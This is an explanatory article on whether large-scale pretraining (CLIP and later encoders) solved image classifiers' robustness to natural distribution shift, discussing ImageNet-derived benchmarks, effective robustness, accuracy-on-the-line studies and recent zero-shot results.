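# Did large-scale pretraining solve robustness to natural distribution shift?

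## What distribution shift is, and what the 2021 problem list asked for

Machine-learning models work best on inputs that resemble the examples they learned from. A driving system trained on photographs of ordinary stop signs may miss a sign that is tilted or half hidden by a branch. It may also stop for a sign it should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Such errors result from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in testing or use.

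The stop signs come from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a widely read list of research problems that gave prominence to failure on rare and extreme events. In the same year, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP stayed accurate on several shifted image tests where specialised methods had failed for years. Whether training on that scale solved the problem depends on which shifts one tests and on what one means by "solved".

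### Training data, test data and types of shift

Developers normally divide labelled examples into a training set, from which the model learns, and a held-out test set, on which they measure its performance. They want to know the model's error rate on all future inputs. This is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a pair (x, y) drawn from D, where f is the model, x is an input, y is its correct label and D is the source of future inputs. Nobody can compute this probability, so developers use the error rate on the test set as an estimate. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that nearly all empirical evaluation in machine learning relies on this substitution. The estimate is reliable when test examples and future inputs come from the same source. With 10,000 test images, chance will rarely move the measured accuracy by more than a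 percentage point. That guarantee no longer holds if the source changes. Researchers call data from the training source in-distribution and data from a different source out-of-distribution.

The joint probability of inputs and labels factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), and the standard classification of shifts is based on which factor changes. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a car is still "car". Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives a medical example where prevention makes an infection rarer, but the people who catch it look as ill as before.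 Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. If doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension, the same reading can lead to a different diagnosis.

Concept shift is perhaps the hardest of these to adapt to, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), because it changes P(y|x), which a supervised model tries to estimate. A model cannot learn the new threshold for hypertension from any amount of data labeled under the old one. Real shifts often mix the types. The image tests that dominate this debate mostly involve covariate shift, since a pencil sketch of a banana is still labeled "banana".

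Shifts also differ in where the shifted data come from. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness, such as by adding blur or simulated fog. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and exactly defined, but natural shifts are closer to the images a deployed camera will capture. Natural shifts also tend to change many things at once, which makes a failure harder to explain.

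### The ImageNet family of tests

Most of the image evidence comes from ImageNet and test sets derived from it. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, which *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists as the standard test set. The derived sets keep some or all of the classes and change the images.

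- ImageNetV2 holds 10,000 new photographs, which Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating ImageNet's own collection process. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) treats it as the mildest shift of the group.
- ObjectNet consists of crowd-sourced photographs with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
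- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 "renditions" of 200 ImageNet classes, among them cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. It comes from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to collect photographs only.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes, by the count in *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025).
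- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept these images because ResNet-50, a widely used image network, got them wrong.
- ImageNet-C is the synthetic member. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the validation images, each at five severities.

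Accuracy can drop even when the data changes very little. Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 as a new test set for ImageNet, choosing images with similar upload dates from the same photo-sharing site and following the original labelling instructions. Models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. Sampling error was far too small to explain the drop. Years of tuning models against the old test might have inflated the old scores, but then the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. The remaining explanation was that the new images were a little harder. The size of this difference is disputed. In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a reanalysis that found statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was put together and, after correcting for them, put the drop at only 3.6 points.

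ImageNet-A, at the other end of the range, consists of images chosen because one network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. For the dragonfly class, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. Removing those that ResNet-50 classified correctly left 8,925. A further filter for variety left 1,452, from which people picked 80. The team put human accuracy on the finished set at roughly 90%. DenseNet-121, a network not used in the selection, scored about 2%, which shows that different networks fail on many of the same images. Because the images were selected for being hard for ResNet-50, a score on the set doesn't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

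### Pretraining, zero-shot use and CLIP

When CLIP appeared, standard practice in computer vision was still to train on hand-labelled collections such as ImageNet. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach that has since taken over. Developers first train a large network on massive and varied data, a step called pretraining. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for one task, or use it zero-shot, with no training examples of the task.

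CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training processes 32,768 images at a time with their captions. It adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for every possible class, in the form "A photo of a banana." CLIP encodes the photograph and the captions, then returns the class whose caption vector is closest in angle to the photograph's vector. With captions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of the test images correctly. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 had trained.

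"Zero-shot" is a weaker claim than it sounds. In computer vision the term had usually meant recognising categories that were absent from training, but Radford and colleagues use it for datasets that were absent from training. They assembled CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs by searching for some 500,000 words and phrases, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. CLIP had almost certainly trained on pictures of bananas, and very likely on drawings of them, though not on ImageNet's particular selection. It is therefore debatable whether ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for CLIP in the way that it is for a model trained only on photographs. The same problem arose before CLIP, when "The Many Faces of Robustness" introduced ImageNet-R. That paper found that pretraining on about a billion Instagram images could help on its test, but it did not credit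 pretraining itself, because Instagram is full of renditions and ImageNet excludes them.

### What the 2021 list said about rare events

Hendrycks and colleagues divided the safety problems of machine learning into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and they opened the robustness part with "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness". The long tail is the many kinds of input, such as the odd stop signs, that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a system receives. A black swan is a rare, high-impact event outside what past data led people to expect. The boundary between the two is blurry. The list's appendix gives the example of the 1987 stock market crash, a risk that a few people recognised and almost everybody else did not. Collecting enough data will capture some long-tail cases, such as tilted stop signs, but not a crisis that has yet to happen.

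"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" states that leveraging "existing massive datasets is not enough to ensure robustness". As evidence, it says that driving models still failed in unusual road scenes after training on internet data and petabytes of driving data, citing a presentation at Tesla's AI Day in 2021. That is one company's account of one task, which is thin support for a general claim. The paper also recommends creating "highly unusual but helpful data sources", including simulated ones, because experience of strange situations makes a system more robust.

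"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also called for benchmarks that favour "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, over "mild" ones, citing a book on financial markets by Benoit Mandelbrot and Richard Hudson for the contrast. ImageNetV2 is mild by this standard and ImageNet-A is wild. But the size of a drop depends on the model as well as the data, so a shift that is wild for ResNet-50 may be mild for its successors. A large drop also doesn't mean that the images show extreme events, since a network can do badly on a photo of a dragonfly in an awkward pose.

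*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* argued that robustness to the long tail requires more than human-level performance, since whole societies coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. It predicted that future systems would work in larger and more tightly connected settings, where feedback loops can cause extreme events, as when automated traders amplified the 2010 "Flash Crash." Because nobody can anticipate everything during training, it called for systems that adapt to a changing world and improve with new experience without being corrupted by poisoned data.

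An ImageNet-style test cannot measure some of what the 2021 list asked for. It presents a frozen model with a fixed set of pictures, so it cannot show whether the model adapts. It also cannot show what the list calls competent errors, such as when a digital assistant uses a credit card correctly but books a flight to the wrong city. Still, the list's appendix places tail risk among the problems expected to see reliable and continual progress.

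### What would count as solving the problem

Robustness could count as solved if models reach high accuracy on shifted tests, if the gap between standard and shifted accuracy disappears, or if systems behave safely in rare and extreme events. Meeting one of these criteria does not guarantee meeting the others.

Accuracy under shift and the accuracy gap can rank models in opposite orders. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is the better choice for the shifted setting, even though its accuracy drops by 14 points and the first model's drops by only 5. Their own measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy under shift predicted from its standard score. In the ImageNet-R experiments, a network hardened against tiny worst-case distortions had a gap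 12.5 points smaller than an ordinary ResNet-50's but did worse on both tests. Its error rates were 25.1% on normal photographs and 68.6% on renditions, compared with 7.9% and 63.9% for the ResNet-50.

It is still reasonable to ask for a zero gap. People have checked the labels of the natural test sets, and humans are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original, so the shifted images are not inherently unrecognizable. This argument is strongest for ImageNetV2 and weaker for a set like ImageNet-A, whose makers sought out difficult images.

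Safety in rare events is a different kind of target, because average accuracy can hide failures in those events. If one stop sign in ten thousand is held upside down by a traffic officer, a model that misreads every such sign and no others still scores 99.99%. A wrong label also doesn't always lead to dangerous behavior. Waymo robotaxis stopped for an Arizona man in a stop-sign T-shirt and drove on once he hid it, according to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*. If the cars took the shirt for a traffic sign, they misclassified it. But the man suggested, as Carscoops reported, that they may have mistaken him for a construction worker holding up a sign. A car that can't tell whether it is facing a man in a T-shirt or a worker with a sign should probably stop.

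## Surveys of many models: accuracy under shift follows standard accuracy

A classifier may beat its predecessor on a shifted test only because it is a better classifier in general. In a hypothetical example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted test only because it started ten points higher. Standard accuracy is a confounder here because it affects the shifted score but isn't what we want to measure. The size of the drop is also an unreliable measure, because drops tend to shrink as models improve. To judge either model, we need to know how an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would do on the shifted images, which requires a survey of many models.

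### Measuring a model against the baseline trend

Taori and colleagues draw each model as a point on a plot, with standard accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy under shift on the vertical axis. Models trained on ImageNet without any special attention to robustness fall close to a single line. This line is the baseline trend, written β(x), and it gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model whose standard accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

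ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy under shift. A model on the trend has ρ = 0, however accurate it is.

The trend is straight only on rescaled axes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in raw percentages cannot continue for long. The logit scale removes this ceiling by replacing an accuracy p with ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Going from 50% to 75% and going from 75% to 90% both triple the odds, so the two improvements are equally large on this scale.

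To illustrate the logit scale with invented numbers, suppose the baseline trend has slope 1 on that scale and passes through a model with 75% standard accuracy and 63% accuracy under shift. The model's odds of a correct answer are 3 to 1 on the standard test and about 1.7 to 1 under shift, so the shift multiplies the odds by about 0.57. Because the slope is 1, the same factor applies to every model on the trend. A model with 90% standard accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to about 5.1 to 1 under shift, or 83.6% accuracy.

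| Illustrative model | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Trend predicts | Gap (points) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75% | 63% | 63% | 12 | 0 |
| More accurate ordinary model | 90% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 6.4 | 0 |
| Model above the trend | 75% | 69% | 63% | 6 | +6 |
| First model of the imagined pair | 80% | 75% | 69.4% | 5 | +5.6 |
| Second model of the imagined pair | 90% | 76% | 83.6% | 14 | −7.6 |

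The gap nearly halves between the first two rows, although neither model has any effective robustness. The third model has about the same gap as the second, but it reaches 69%, while an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would reach 63%. Measured effective robustness also depends on the scale used to fit the trend. In raw percentages, a line of slope 1 through the same starting point would predict 78% for the 90% model, so 5.6 points that count as ordinary improvement under the logit trend would count as effective robustness.

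Effective robustness has a loophole, which is that a model can gain it by getting worse. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe a simple way to do this: take a working classifier and let it answer at random on some of the images. Suppose the 90% model in the table chooses among ten classes and guesses on just under a fifth of its inputs. Its standard accuracy falls to 75% and its shifted accuracy to about 69.8%, which puts it almost 7 points above the trend. Nobody would want this model. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a modified model f′ directly with the model f from which it was made:

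τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

The guessing model has a relative robustness of about −14 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

### What 204 ImageNet models showed

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. They classed 78 models as standard and fitted the baseline trend to these alone. Another 86 used some method meant to improve robustness, such as training on distorted images, and 30 had trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet set. These counts fall ten short of the total. The conditions included seven natural shifts, as well as synthetic ones such as blur, noise and deliberate attacks.

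Four of the natural shifts involve new collections of pictures: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. When a collection covers only some of ImageNet's classes, the survey compares accuracy on it with accuracy on the same classes in the ImageNet test. The table shows how well standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy on each set, measured by r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy among standard models that the line accounts for. The last two columns give correlations between robustness to synthetic changes and effective robustness on the natural set, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

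| Natural test set | Fit of the baseline trend (r²) | Correlation with robustness to image corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

On ImageNetV2, a standard model's ImageNet score predicts its score on the new photographs almost exactly, whatever its architecture. The fit is looser on YTBB-Robust, which Taori and colleagues attribute to categories that don't match ImageNet's well, and perhaps to the small number of images. The number of images is a weak explanation, because ImageNet-Vid-Robust has even fewer and a closer fit.

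The correlations were discouraging for a large body of work on synthetic robustness. Many of the 86 models resisted the synthetic changes they were designed to handle, but on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet this resistance was almost uncorrelated with their position relative to the trend. On the video sets, resistance to corruptions was moderately correlated with that position, and some methods helped. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 points of relative robustness on YTBB-Robust, but the benefit did not carry over consistently to the other sets.

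Two further natural shifts test whether a model is consistent across neighbouring video frames, which look nearly identical to a person. A model is scored as correct only if it classifies every frame in a short window correctly. Here adversarially trained models, which learn to withstand tiny worst-case distortions, scored above the trend by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Their relative robustness was still negative on both sets, with adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 scoring 8.5 points below the standard network on the first and 0.7 points below it on the second.

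Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and unreliable. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above the trend, and networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above it. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, which used Google's internal collection of 300 million images, scored 1.1 points above the trend, so its accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection showed no gain, with an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

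To isolate the effect of dataset size, Taori and colleagues trained models on successively halved fractions of ImageNet's images, from one half to one thirty-second. In a separate experiment, they used only 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but left the models on the same trend. This is evidence against more data of the same kind producing effective robustness, at least up to ImageNet's size. It doesn't show what happens with hundreds of millions of images from other sources, and Taori and colleagues suggested that an effect might appear only once standard accuracy is nearly saturated.

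The size of the gain also depends a lot on the test. On ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions, models trained on extra data rose as much as 29.1 points above the trend. Specialised methods did well there too. A combination of two augmentation techniques, which train a network on artificially altered images, gained 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained network gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 of relative robustness. The finding that robustness methods fail on natural shifts therefore holds much better for photographic test sets than for renditions. The large gains from extra data may simply come from renditions in the web collections used for training.

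Taori and colleagues concluded that even a thousand times more data was far from closing the gaps and that progress would probably require new algorithmic ideas. Within a year, CLIP, which combined a new training method with a new dataset, departed from the ImageNet trend.

### Why the ImageNet-A plot bends

The plot for the seventh natural shift, ImageNet-A, has a different shape. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5%, about the same as guessing at random among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call this bend a "knee" and fit a separate line on each side of it.

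The knee comes from the filtering, which kept only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Weaker networks mostly make the same mistakes and add others, so their accuracy is also near zero.

The steep rise among models more accurate than ResNet-50 is largely arithmetic. Removing the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly cut the dragonfly pool from 81,413 to 8,925. A network that is one percentage point more accurate than ResNet-50 on the original pool classifies about 814 more photographs correctly, so it must get at least that many of the remaining 8,925 right. A one-point gain on the whole pool therefore becomes a gain of at least nine points on the remainder. This matches the observed slope only roughly, because the real test set went through further filters and its photographs are not a sample of ImageNet's own. But filtering by one model's failures will magnify small improvements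 in any later model.

Something similar happened in language processing with Swag, a test of commonsense inference whose makers had also filtered out questions that existing models could answer. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later the language model BERT scored 86%. A jump like this shows that the new model does not share the old one's mistakes, but it is poor evidence that a general weakness has gone away. The same is true of fast progress on ImageNet-A. The 2021 problem list called for tests with large accuracy drops, and filtering is the easiest way to get one, but the resulting difficulty may be specific to one generation of models.

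### Straight lines beyond ImageNet

Miller and colleagues tested whether ImageNet and its descendants were a special case, using more than 3,000 trained models and several unrelated tasks. For each task, they trained many models on one source of data, tested them on that source and on a shifted one, and checked whether the two accuracies fell along a line. They plotted accuracy on the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale but based on the normal distribution.

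| Training source | Shifted test | Models | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection process | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes drawn from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered household objects) | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
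| FMoW (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), pretrained models | Cameras absent from training | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Cameras absent from training | 63 | 0.536 |

These lines fit a wide range of models. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which look up the most similar training images, fall on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern deep networks. Changing a network's size or training settings, stopping its training early, or training it on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the images moves it along the line but not off it. The result for smaller training sets agrees with the ImageNet subsampling experiments.

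The effect of pretraining varied by task. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were more accurate on both the standard and shifted tests, but they stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch. The networks trained from scratch fit their line loosely (R² = 0.536), so this comparison is less precise than on the other tasks. Weight decay, a fine-tuning setting that discourages large weights, also changed the relationship.

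Miller and colleagues conjecture that the difference arises because ImageNet shows animals from many angles, which may help a network cope with a new camera position. That would be of little use for satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. If this is right, pretraining helps to the extent that it supplies variation missing from the task's own training data. The experiment did not test the conjecture directly.

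When ImageNet networks are tested on CIFAR-10 without any CIFAR-10 training, their training should give them no advantage on the original test set over its repeat. The line relating their accuracy on the two sets lies closer to equal accuracy than the line for models trained on CIFAR-10, so part of the usual drop must come from fitting the training source too closely. But their accuracy is still lower on the repeated set, which suggests that it is somewhat harder for current methods, even though people do about equally well on both.

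The linear trend did not hold for every shift. Camelyon17 tests whether models can find tumour tissue in microscope slides from a hospital not seen in training. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so standard accuracy would be almost useless for choosing between them. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong augmentation narrowed it.

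Some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 also broke the pattern. With Gaussian noise, which alters each pixel independently, R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues instead used noise with the same covariance as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in real images, R² rose to 0.93. This shows that the type of shift matters as well as its strength, and it fits a simple mathematical model the team proposed for the lines.

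### What a survey of existing models leaves open

These lines describe the models that people happened to build. All 78 standard models in the ImageNet survey learned from the same 1.28 million training images, and researchers had designed most of them to score well on the same test. Someone who found a method that lost two points on ImageNet but gained five under shift might well have discarded it before it could be surveyed. The work on CIFAR-10 includes much more varied methods, but those models also learned from a single source. Miller and colleagues therefore limit their formal conjecture to models trained in the usual way on data from the original source, and they say their evidence falls short of proof.

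The trend also doesn't establish what causes accuracy under shift to rise. Any change that raises standard accuracy may raise shifted accuracy too. Or better designs may help on both tests, while a trick that exploits some peculiarity of ImageNet would help only on the standard one. Both possibilities would produce the same plot if none of the surveyed models used such a trick. Experiments that retrain a model with one thing changed are better evidence, and Miller and colleagues ran many of these, varying training length, training-set size and model settings. Changing those factors moves a model along the line, at least on the tasks they tried.

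The surveys have no such control for pretraining. The two networks trained on Google's 300 million images differed in architecture and training method, so the 1.3-point gap between them has several possible explanations. The Instagram models differ from the 11,000-class model in images, labels and number of examples. A survey can show that some models trained on more data are above the trend, but not which of these factors is responsible.

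Average accuracy also hides changes in individual predictions. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a drop in accuracy is the share of images that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. A model that goes from right to wrong on 10% of images and from wrong to right on 4% has the same six-point drop as one that goes from right to wrong on 6% and corrects none. The first model is less predictable for a driver or a patient, but a plot of accuracies puts both at the same point.

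### Tests of the trend since 2025

Recent work mostly assumes the trend and controls for it. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image changes that vary continuously in strength, found that larger models lose less accuracy under shift. Its analysis then removed the part of shifted accuracy that standard accuracy explains. In DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, the remaining correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.358. Larger models did better under shift because their standard accuracy was higher, but they did slightly worse than the trend predicts. In language processing, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies the same correction before testing whether success on one shifted test correlates with success on another, because the correlation would otherwise mostly reflect how good the models are overall.

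The most direct challenge comes from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. A spurious correlation is a pattern, such as a link between an animal and daylight, that improves a model's accuracy on data from its training source but lowers it elsewhere. Researchers had taken the upward trend as a sign that such patterns rarely do harm in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and wrote a search procedure, OODSelect, to find shifted test images on which models with higher standard accuracy do worse.

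Across models, standard accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. The search found 55,000 of the 71,433 images, about three quarters, on which the correlation was −0.60. For wildlife cameras, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, roughly a sixth of the total. The X-ray subsets had some medical meaning, since models that improved overall got worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT EECS account of the work, explains that the best model in one setting can be the worst in another.

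Because the procedure searches for a reversal, finding one is less surprising than it would be in a random sample, and ImageNet-A shows how selection can shape a plot. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The reversal persisted even when the two groups came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the search had not simply collected hard or mislabelled pictures. In some datasets, the search found few images that reversed the trend. On PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons must recognise sketches, only about 6% of the images gave a clear reversal. The study establishes that a strong overall trend can coexist with large groups in which it reverses, but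 it does not measure how often a hospital's patients, for example, would resemble such a group.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading benchmarks and found that accuracy under shift still rises with standard accuracy on most of them. They argue that such benchmarks leave out the shifts that would expose a model's reliance on spurious patterns. If they are right, a high score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model no longer relies on such patterns.

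Salaudeen and colleagues also applied models pretrained on images and text from the web to the reversed subsets, without further training. The correlations were positive again, from 0.62 on one dataset to 1.00 on the tumour slides. Salaudeen and colleagues reject the interpretation that these models are immune to the shortcuts that misled the others. The models had not trained specifically on either side of the split, so both sides may be equally unfamiliar to them. Alternatively, both sides may have been in the training data, since many of the datasets are public. In either case, the horizontal axis no longer shows accuracy on the source the model learned from, which makes the baseline trend less meaningful.

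In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) retrained language models instead of surveying them. They compared losses rather than accuracies. A language model's loss measures how little probability it gave to the correct text, so lower is better. They plotted loss on general text against loss on test questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved states of models during training. Each setup produced a smooth curve, and they then changed one part of the setup at a time to see whether the curve moved.

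Changing the pretraining data substantially shifted the relation between a model's loss on general text and its results on test questions. Removing duplicate documents from a collection shifted it slightly. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a network with a very different internal design, had little effect, as did changing the model's size or the optimizer settings. The models the team trained had only about 420 million parameters in their standard size, and general text and test questions are not a matched pair like ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Still, the result is stronger evidence than a survey could give that, with architecture and tokenizer held fixed, two language models with the same loss on general text can differ on the test questions because they learned from different data.

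## Comparisons of released models: CLIP and its successors

In a 2020 survey by Taori and colleagues, models trained on extra data typically scored only a point or two above the baseline trend on ImageNetV2. A year later, CLIP scored almost six points higher on that test than an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy, and its lead was far larger on other shifted tests.

### CLIP against a network of equal ImageNet accuracy

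Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet's labels. Both classify 76.2% of the ImageNet test images correctly, so ImageNet accuracy cannot explain any difference between them on other test sets.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP (2021) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
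| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative. That dataset's images were selected using ResNet-50, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network, so its score was bound to be low. The difference on ImageNetV2 is the smallest, at 5.8 points, but it is a clear departure from the baseline trend because ordinary models follow that trend almost exactly there. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, ResNet-101 loses 11.9 points and CLIP loses 6.1, roughly half as much.

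CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy, averaged over seven natural shifts (these five and two sets of video frames). That figure can't be calculated from the table because it compares standard and shifted accuracy on the same classes. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 classes, and choosing among 200 is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, so CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet itself.

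Copies of the test images in CLIP's training data explain little of this. Radford and colleagues searched for such copies in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. ObjectNet had no overlap because its photographs appeared after the training set was complete. The search covered only duplicates, not sketches in general.

Some of CLIP's advantage comes from flexible labels. ImageNet has no "person" class, so earlier studies scored a network on video frames of people by pooling its predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. With CLIP, one can write a caption for "person" instead. Writing captions to match each test's class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly because accuracy on one of the video sets rose by 26.9 points. This flexibility is useful in practice but has little to do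 with recognising unfamiliar images.

CLIP also failed on some very easy images. It read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, compared with 99.75% for people. In *CLIP*, the post announcing the model, OpenAI gave this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the pretraining data did not cover.

### Scores on the same tests today

The 2021 scores are now well out of date. In 2025, Google DeepMind released the family of encoders described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025), and Meta released the one described in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang et al., 2025). Both follow CLIP's basic design but learn from billions of captioned web images. The zero-shot scores below come from the comparison in *Perception Encoder*.

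| Test set | Classes | SigLIP 2, largest | Perception Encoder, largest | Perception Encoder, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 85.0% | 85.4% | 78.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | 79.8% | 80.2% | 71.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 77.4% | 76.5% | 66.1% |
| ObjectNet | 113 | 88.0% | 88.2% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 96.6% | 96.5% | 88.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 90.5% | 92.6% | 62.4% |

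The largest encoders have little room left to improve on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. They misclassify fewer than 4% of ImageNet-R images, and the best score on ImageNet-A is above the estimated human accuracy of roughly 90%. ObjectNet leaves a little more room for improvement. Perception Encoder scores 88.2% on the classes shared with ImageNet but 79.0% when choosing among all 313 ObjectNet classes.

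Perception Encoder still scores 5.2 points lower on ImageNetV2 and 8.9 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet. The scores are directly comparable because both test sets cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Progress on sketches seems to have slowed, since CoCa, an earlier model trained on Google's internal data, had already reached 77.6% on ImageNet-Sketch.

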